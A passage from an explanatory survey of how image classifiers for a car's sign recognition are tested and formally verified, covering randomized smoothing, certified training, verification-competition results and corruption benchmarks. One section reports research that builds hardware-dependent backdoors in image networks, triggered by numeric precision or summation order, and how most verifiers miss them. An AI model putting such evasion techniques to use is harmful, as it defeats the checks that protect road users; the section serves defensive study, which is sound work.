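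A deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, using the same software library as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it never splits. On the main set of benchmarks, SuperSimple's basic attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182. Without splitting, it produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks leave out questions that simple linear bounds can answer.

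The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is built. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing the function it computes, and verifiers then take longer to prove the same property.

### Randomized smoothing

Another approach ignores the network's internal structure. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned an ordinary classifier *f* into a "smoothed" one by adding random noise to the image many times and taking the answer that *f* gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If *f* gives the correct class on noisy copies of *x* with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change smaller than

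*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The radius *R* limits the ℓ₂ norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. (A slightly more general formula also uses the probability of the second most likely class, and gives a larger radius when the remaining answers are spread over several classes.)

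The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of errors, in which all the images *f* gets wrong lie beyond a flat boundary. If a noisy copy of *x* falls on the correct side with probability *p*, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. A smaller change leaves the image on the correct side, so more than half of its noisy copies also fall there. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement with the same *p* is worse.

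Suppose a tester makes 10,000 noisy copies of a stop-sign photograph with σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers "stop sign" for 9,930 of them. The tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. This radius covers a change of 148/255 to a single pixel value, or of about 2.7/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 photograph. In a 224-by-224 photograph, it covers a change of only 0.4/255 to each value, which is less than the smallest step a digital image can record. Developers can raise σ for larger images, because a network can average noise over neighbouring pixels, but too much noise hides the sign.

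Smoothing works for networks of any size because it doesn't require a verifier to analyse the network's units. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5. However, the guarantee is weaker than a proof because the tester estimates *p* from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

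The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to use the noisy vote on the road. With 10,000 copies of each frame and 30 frames a second, it would have to run the network 300,000 times a second. A smaller vote would be faster, but the car would sometimes get a different answer from the one the tester certified.

### Certified training

Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst image an attack has found. Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, usually from interval bounds, and reduces that upper bound.

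Suppose interval bounds show that, for the stop-sign frame with scores of 4.1, 3.2 and 0.5, the stop-sign score can't fall below 2.9 and the other two can't rise above 4.2 and 1.1. Training computes the loss as if all three scores reached these limits at once, then adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. In this example, the loss is 1.58, compared with 0.36 for the unaltered frame.

Interval bounds are the loosest of the methods above, but computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so they can be used at every training step. Training with them pushes the network towards parameters that give narrow intervals and few undecided units, but many accurate networks don't have such parameters. MTL-IBP therefore trains on a weighted sum of the interval loss and an ordinary attack's loss, and leaves the final proof to a stronger verifier.

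Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed six networks trained this way, which Ladner and colleagues list as state of the art. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. "CNN-7" is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test set and limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
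|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These figures don't show which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. If every timed-out image were safe, the wide network's true figure would be 74.61% and the narrower one's 72.62%. The wide network may simply be harder to verify. Across all six networks, the 2,994 runs that timed out took a total of 35 days of computing.

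Faster verification would not solve the problem at 8/255. Even if all the timed-out images were safe, the better network would reach only 36.83%. The top RobustBench entry keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, although a better attack might lower that figure. The certified network is also 36 points behind that entry on unaltered images, where no verifier is involved.

### The verification competition

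VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues set out the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally total no more than six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and the teams choose their settings before they see the final instances.

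A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track.

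Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented on 24 July, had 24 regular and 6 extended ones. Here are the regular-track results for six leading tools, where "solved" means proved or refuted:

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2025 solved (of 2,699) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | 2026 solved (of 3,373) |
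|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | not entered | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |

(The 2025 scores count only counterexamples that the organisers could reproduce exactly. With a small allowance for rounding error, α,β-CROWN had the full 1,600.)

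The top tools increasingly resemble one another. Both reports conclude that the best results come from combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, also works this way. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished within 3% of a verifier that several research groups had developed over years.

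A solved rate of around 95% reflects the choice of benchmark questions more than how well verifiers handle neural networks in general. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 regular instances came from one benchmark on sentence classification, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Benchmark designers also choose networks that verifiers might be able to handle. To make a vision transformer verifiable, for example, the α,β-CROWN team cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced one of its standard components with a simpler one.

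The vision-transformer and traffic-sign benchmarks moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026. This suggests that more teams now consider them worth attempting, but the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, mostly changed little on image networks. It solved 125 of 200 vision-transformer instances in 2025 and 123 in 2026. On a TinyImageNet network with 3.6 million parameters, it went from 175 to 177 of 200. Its clearest gain was on CIFAR-100, from 129 to 160 of 200. The exact instances can differ from year to year, so small differences mean little.

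### How far this is from a car's camera

The benchmarks closest to camera-based perception show what α,β-CROWN could and couldn't settle in 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
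| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Carmakers rarely publish the sizes of their networks, so standard research models have to serve as a comparison. ViT-Base, a common vision transformer, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the ones in the competition. Those small transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the limit on changes is 1/255, the smallest step in a digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions open. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest questions, along with those where a strong attack succeeded. (A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark has few false properties that would expose a mistaken proof.)

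The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Difficulty depends more on how many units the permitted changes leave undecided. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow changes to just one pixel. Others allow changes to every pixel, so the result is still an achievement, but it covers only 18 properties of one network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each.

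Image size is a further obstacle. A car's front camera typically records at least a million pixels, or three million values, per frame. That is about a thousand times as many as in a CIFAR-10 photograph and twenty times as many as in VGG-16's input. Only one benchmark in the table, from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, has a comparable number of inputs. Every tool that solved any of its six instances did so by finding counterexamples, so the competition has not yet produced a proof at this scale.

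The permitted changes are also tiny compared with a vehicle's motion. MetaRoom covers small camera movements, which are much closer to a car's situation than independent changes to each pixel, but a typical instance allows a movement of only 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 0.01 millimetres in less than a microsecond.

Many systems, however, first locate a sign in the frame and then pass only a small cropped image to a separate classifier. That classifier could be about the size of the competition's traffic-sign networks, the largest of which takes images of 64 by 64 pixels and classifies 96.45% of German road signs correctly. The benchmark tests nine images at each of five limits on the change to pixel values, from 1 to 15, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

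In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances, so at least seven of the nine images have one even at the smallest limit. No tool proved any property in either year. These networks are small enough for a verifier to find counterexamples, and they mostly fail because they aren't robust.

Certified training would make such a classifier's properties easier to prove, but present evidence suggests that its developers would have to choose between a very small perturbation limit and a large loss of accuracy. At a limit of 2/255, the more accurate of the two certified CIFAR-10 networks misclassifies 15% of unaltered photographs, and at 8/255 the more accurate one misclassifies 42%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network.

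## When a proof does not hold for the deployed software

A verifier analyzes a mathematical function whose inputs and parameters are exact real numbers. The car runs a program that approximates this function with rounded numbers. A proof that the margin stays positive applies to the function, so the program could still compute a negative margin for an image the proof covers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the function, and practically sound if they hold for the program in the environment where it runs.

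### Sums that depend on their order

Most neural networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), the format can represent only even numbers. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 therefore has to round, and under the usual rule it gets 16,777,216 again. The same three numbers then have two different sums:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
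- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Each unit in a network may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits these sums into parts and computes them in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it can even change from one run to the next.

Rounding can also break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. The function *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as *x* increases. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003.

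Errors this small rarely change an answer unless the margin is close to zero. Manino and colleagues translated small networks from the verification competition into C, along with 208 properties for which other tools had found counterexamples. For 206 of them, at least one counterexample still violated the property in the C program. So for ordinary small networks, the program usually behaves as the function predicts. However, someone who tries to make the two differ can succeed much more often than chance would.

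### A backdoor that depends on the hardware

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another. They took an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier and added a "detector", a unit that only sums constants. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Other units change the network's answer when the detector's result is the value the attacker chose. One version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

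Three other detectors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. The hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a number so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with the large number, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor.

The researchers ran the order-based networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two processor types (CPU and graphics processor) and two batch sizes (one and ten images). They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on all the networks. A set-up counted as catching a backdoor if it refused to verify any of 100 test images.

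| Backdoor | What activates it | Environments where it was active | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit arithmetic in one version, 64-bit in the other | All with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | Many departures from left-to-right order | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | Adding the large number in the first half of the sum | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | Adding the large number first or second | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

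With Order 1, the network's accuracy on the same graphics processor and library rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch grew from one image to ten. Every verifier detected this backdoor because interval bounds allow for rounding at each step, and the resulting range covered both the normal and the harmful value. With Order 2, the same bounds cover the harmful value only if the verifier happens to add numbers in a suitable order or uses unusually wide intervals. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes to luck.

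These attacks require someone who can tamper with the network and knows a good deal about the computer that will run it. A carmaker that buys a trained network from a supplier therefore has more reason to worry than one that trained its own. Order 3 was never active in any environment tested, so nobody has yet seen an error caused by this gap in the verifiers' guarantee. The precision backdoor is more serious because it worked as designed and every verifier missed it.

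Szász and colleagues describe when a practically sound verifier would be possible, though they do not offer one. If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier that computes interval bounds in that order is sound for the program. A carmaker could arrange this because it chooses the car's chips and software, but it would have to give up some of the optimisations that make graphics processors fast. Without a fixed order, the verifier would have to find the worst order for every sum, which the researchers suspect is itself NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places, is another option because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

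### Verifying the program itself

The more direct approach is to verify the code. Engineers already use software verifiers to look for bugs in device drivers and other C programs, and these tools model the exact bits of each floating-point number. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs taken from neural networks, ranging from single functions to complete networks. Each program came with a property to check. Where they could, the researchers established in advance whether the property held, in some cases by trying every possible 32-bit input. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

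On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 and made no errors.

Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems on single layers with two to ten values, but less than 10% in every category of problems on complete networks. On one set, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, ten of them on networks whose layers had only four units. The networks from the verification competition, with 64 to 512 units, were at the limit of what any tool could handle. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers have around a million parameters or more, so nobody is close to verifying the code of even a small sign classifier in this way.

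Verifiers that reason at the bit level can also have bugs. Versions of ESBMC from 2022 and 2023 reported many unsafe programs as safe because of a faulty algorithm. Its developers discovered the fault only after Manino's group released an earlier version of the benchmark. ESBMC's wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

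### Questions with known answers

Neural-network verifiers have bugs too, and these are hard to find. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the competition's organisers can't tell whether the proof is right. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all the vision-transformer questions in the 2023 competition. These proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

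Researchers have since written questions to which they already know the answer. Zhou and colleagues hide counterexamples inside networks:

1. Pick an input from an artificial data set, a random altered version of it within the permitted limit, and a random wrong class.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class on that one altered input, but only by a small margin, since a large one would help an attack to find it.
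3. At the same time, use adversarial training to make the network answer correctly on other altered inputs.
4. Run a stronger attack, and discard the question if it finds a counterexample.

The benchmark has 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, hidden so that a verifier's preliminary attack should miss them and the tool has to attempt a proof. Any proof it reports for these properties is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. It also includes ordinary questions so that developers can't assume every property is false. In the 2025 competition's version, however, every question has a counterexample, so a tool could avoid errors by never reporting a proof.

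The competition's SAT ReLU networks, which encode logic puzzles, avoid this weakness because half of the 100 puzzles have a solution and half have none. Manino and colleagues generate a similar set. For a puzzle with a solution, they choose the solution first and add only conditions that it satisfies. For a puzzle without one, they start with the contradiction "*a* and not *a*", then repeatedly replace a condition *c* with two longer ones, "*c* or *b*" and "*c* or not *b*", which can both hold only if *c* does.

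A later paper repaired part of the 2017 proof that neural-network verification is NP-complete. The proof used a test that was meant to accept only 0 and 1 but accepted every number between them as well. The replacement test requires *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) = 0, which within that range is true only for 0 and 1.

Puzzles look little like image classifiers, and the hidden counterexamples test only for false proofs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case with VeriStress-GT, 225 questions where the network is robust by construction. In one design, the margin is a positive constant plus terms of the form ReLU(*s* + *b*) − ReLU(*s* + *c*), with *b* greater than *c*. Each term is at least zero for any image, so the margin is always positive. But a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately does not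 account for their shared *s*, and may fail to rule out a negative margin.

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers, and several wrongly reported counterexamples, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for instance, when the limit on input changes was set to 99.9% of the smallest change that makes the network fail, which they had computed exactly. In a separate test with limits just above the exact value, they found a bug that made one popular verifier produce false proofs. Its developers have since fixed the bug. False proofs are the more serious error because they could put an unsafe classifier on the road, while false counterexamples waste engineers' time.

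Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For the 22 questions about polynomial networks, the researchers confirmed robustness with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which can miss a counterexample, as an attack can.

### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

A counterexample ought to be easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. In the 2025 competition, however, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples changed the network's answer on one machine and not on another, because of rounding. They had not seen this in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. These are the incorrect results on the regular track:

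| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

SobolBox accounts for most of these errors. It samples inputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation, and its developer describes such answers as unsound. The other tools' combined errors rose from 7 to 58. For every tool, the increase in errors equals the drop in accepted proofs, so a tolerance of one millionth turned 433 accepted proofs into errors.

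The 433 were not necessarily all wrong. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance slightly changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, the altered image must lie exactly within the permitted limits, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise, because their reference program also rounds.

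For the stop-sign car, an engineer can check a borderline counterexample by running it on the car's computer, where the classifier runs. A borderline proof is harder to check because no single run can confirm it.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could also write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, so that engineers would have to trust only the checker. In the earlier two-pixel example, branch and bound needed three cases to prove that a margin of 2.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ stays positive, so the written proof would have one entry per case. The entry for the case with both units on would give *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2 because *x*₁ ≤ 1.

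The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility and that each sum is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or tuned its bounds, which involve most of the complicated code.

Proof records can be very large because they need an entry for every branch the verifier closed, and a hard question can have a huge number of branches. Since verification is NP-complete, most computer scientists would expect some robust networks to have no short proof of robustness. The checker should also calculate with exact fractions, which is far slower than rounded arithmetic on a graphics processor. Developers also have to build proof production into each verifier. Zhou and colleagues note that existing implementations work only with a particular verifier, so they can't test the others. Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

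Checked proofs would have caught Marabou's error in 2023. They would not catch the backdoors that depend on numerical precision or the order of operations, because the proofs are about real numbers. To catch those, the checker would also have to model the arithmetic of the deployed program.

### Violations that are not mistakes

A verifier can also check a property correctly when the property itself requires the wrong label for an image. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, shows a handwritten 0 that α,β-CROWN altered within the permitted limit until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, so a person might well give it the same label.

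To estimate how often this happens, they ran α,β-CROWN on about 1,000 handwritten digits with a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255), and it found counterexamples for 695 of them. They used nine other networks as a stand-in for a human expert and accepted any label that at least three of the nine gave. By this test, 48 of the 695 were not real mistakes. The researchers then checked the images themselves and judged that the nine networks had wrongly accepted some labels and wrongly rejected others. Their corrections raised the number to 79, or 11%. The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the corrected figure was 35 out of 615, or 6%.

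Afzal and colleagues then changed the property. If the nine networks classified a digit as either a 1 or a 7, the classifier violated the new property only if it gave some other answer for an altered version. The share of reported violations that were not real mistakes fell to 3%, but the number of digits for which α,β-CROWN could prove the property rose only from 294 to 307. They correctly conclude that the standard property can be too strict, but this network had not been trained to resist attacks and made hundreds of real mistakes under either definition.

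"The label must not change within 8/255" is a convenient substitute for the real requirement, that the classifier correctly identify what the image shows. The two differ when an image is close to the boundary between two classes, as a small, distant or blurred sign may be. Allowing several labels for such images is sensible, but somebody has to decide which ones. Using other networks to decide is risky, because they may share the classifier's errors. Of the 48 counterexamples excused on the basis of the nine networks' labels, people judged 13 to be real mistakes. For the car, the choice of labels should also depend on the hazard. Accepting either of two speed limits on an unreadable sign may do little harm, but if a property accepts both "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign", a verifier could prove the classifier correct on a frame where the car fails to brake.

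## Testing with degraded images and unfamiliar data

Attack tests and formal proofs cover only small changes to a labelled photograph, but fog can change most pixels by far more than 8/255, and signs can differ between countries. To test classifiers in these conditions, researchers degrade photographs in software or take new ones in other places, then count the errors. They use the same images for every classifier, so the result measures average performance on that fixed set, not the worst case.

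### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most corruption tests follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote programs that degrade ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in a photograph taken in poor light), shot noise (from the randomness of light itself) and impulse noise (stray pixels from bit errors).
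- Blur: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on degradations it was not trained on.

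Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, which makes raw error rates hard to compare. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the foggy photographs and 56.5% of those with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, misclassifies about 54.1% and 32.2%. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates gives ResNet-50 corruption errors of 54.1/81.9 = 66% for fog and 32.2/56.5 = 57% for brightness. Its mCE would be 61.5% with only these two corruptions, but it is 76.7% over all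 15.

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtract each network's error rate on clean photographs, which is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's relative score for fog is (54.1 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5) = 79%, so by this measure it is less sensitive to fog than AlexNet. But its relative score averaged over all 15 corruptions is 105%, which means that corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's on average. Its lower mCE therefore comes mostly from its higher general accuracy. ResNet-50's error rate rises from 24% on clean photographs to about 61% on degraded ones.

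Cleaning up degraded images before classifying them can make a classifier perform worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal filter before ResNet-50, the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

They also built sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the one before, much as a sign grows in the camera's view when a car approaches. In the sequences that gradually change an object's size, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. It classified images into 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so a classifier with three classes would presumably change its prediction less often.

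### Blur and fog that depend on distance

ImageNet-C takes no account of how far away anything in the photograph is. In real fog, distant objects disappear first. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used depth information to create 20 corruptions, most of which depend on the geometry of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model, in which a pixel showing an object at distance *d* gets the colour

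*I* = *R* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*)

*R* is the object's own colour, *A* is the colour of the fog and β is the fog's thickness. With β = 0.03 per metre, a stop sign 20 metres away keeps 55% of its own colour, and one 60 metres away keeps only 17%. If a tester instead applied the 20-metre level of fog to the whole frame, the test would overstate how well the classifier reads distant signs, which it must recognise early enough for a fast car to stop in time.

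For motion blur, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of points, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the views, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones. For focus blur, it divides the scene into layers and blurs each according to its distance from the layer in focus. To test occlusion, Kar and colleagues move the viewpoint until one object stands in front of another, such as a plant in front of a fridge, whereas earlier tests deleted random patches of the image. One network's performance on fridges fell little until about half the fridge was hidden, while its performance on couches fell steadily.

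Ordinary photographs have no depth measurements, so for ImageNet a second network has to estimate them. Simulating occlusion requires a labelled three-dimensional model of the whole scene, which most collections of photographs lack. To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with the output of a commercial effects program, and found that a network's errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80. Because both are simulations, this does not show that either matches a real lens.

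Networks ranked in roughly the same order on ImageNet images with 3D corruptions as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For instance, combining two popular training methods helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C, the older benchmark, may therefore be specific to its 15 corruptions.

### When fog stops being unfamiliar

The networks first tested on ImageNet-C had trained mostly on clean photographs, so its corrupted images were new to them. Many later networks trained on hundreds of millions of images collected from the web, including foggy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A high score on ImageNet-C might now mean that a network handles unfamiliar images well, or only that it trained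 on similar ones.

A classifier that learned fog from examples still works in fog, but its score is no longer good evidence of how it would handle a problem missing from its training data.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions too strange to be common even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, then tested 58 vision networks and 19 people on the results. The photographs were sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to choose a class.

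| Distortion | What it does | Best network | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
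| Geometric shapes | Scatters circles, squares and stars over the image | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Scatters fragments of other photographs over it | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single network averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. All these networks date from 2024 or earlier.

One large network averaged 57% accuracy on photographs with six kinds of distortion. After Li and colleagues trained it on photographs with the same distortions, it averaged 88%. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs was above 99% both times. The distorted photographs therefore still contain enough information for a network to classify most of them correctly, and most of the original errors came from a lack of training on the distortions. However, the network may have learned methods that work only on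 those six.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. People were far ahead a few years earlier, but the result doesn't mean that a network would be as dependable as a human driver. The people had only seconds to look, and the networks made different mistakes from theirs. Two of the networks' three big leads came on shapes and stickers, which hide between 62% and 93% of the object, and there the networks probably relied on the background. LAION-C is also a stand-in for surprises in general, and some of its distortions, such as mosaics of tiny pictures, will never appear on a real stop sign. It is not known whether success on mosaics predicts success with mud on the lens.

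### New photographs from new places

Testing some changes requires new photographs. The mildest such test repeats the original data collection as closely as possible. Researchers did this for ImageNet, and networks scored lower on the new set, ImageNet-V2, even though it should hardly differ from the original. Networks also do worse on re-collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, while people score about the same on those as on the original.

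*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents data sets in which the differences between training and test data come from real applications. In one, a network is trained to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested on samples from another hospital, where staff stain and scan them differently. In another, the network identifies animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test pictures come from cameras at new locations with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. A third uses satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and images from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and scores the network on the region of the world where it does worst.

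*Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) points out that high scores on existing traffic-sign test sets were little evidence of how well classifiers work in bad conditions, because those sets included few such conditions. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had addressed this gap in *CURE-TSR* with a collection of signs in difficult conditions, drawn from real and simulated environments.

Signs also differ between countries. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained small networks on German signs and tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) then put their best networks forward for formal verification, and they became the traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP. The network that scores 96.45% on German signs gets 88.17% of the Belgian ones right. The one that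 did best on Chinese signs has these results:

| Test signs | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 95.28% | 4.72% |
| Belgian | 87.78% | 12.22% |
| Chinese | 83.90% | 16.10% |

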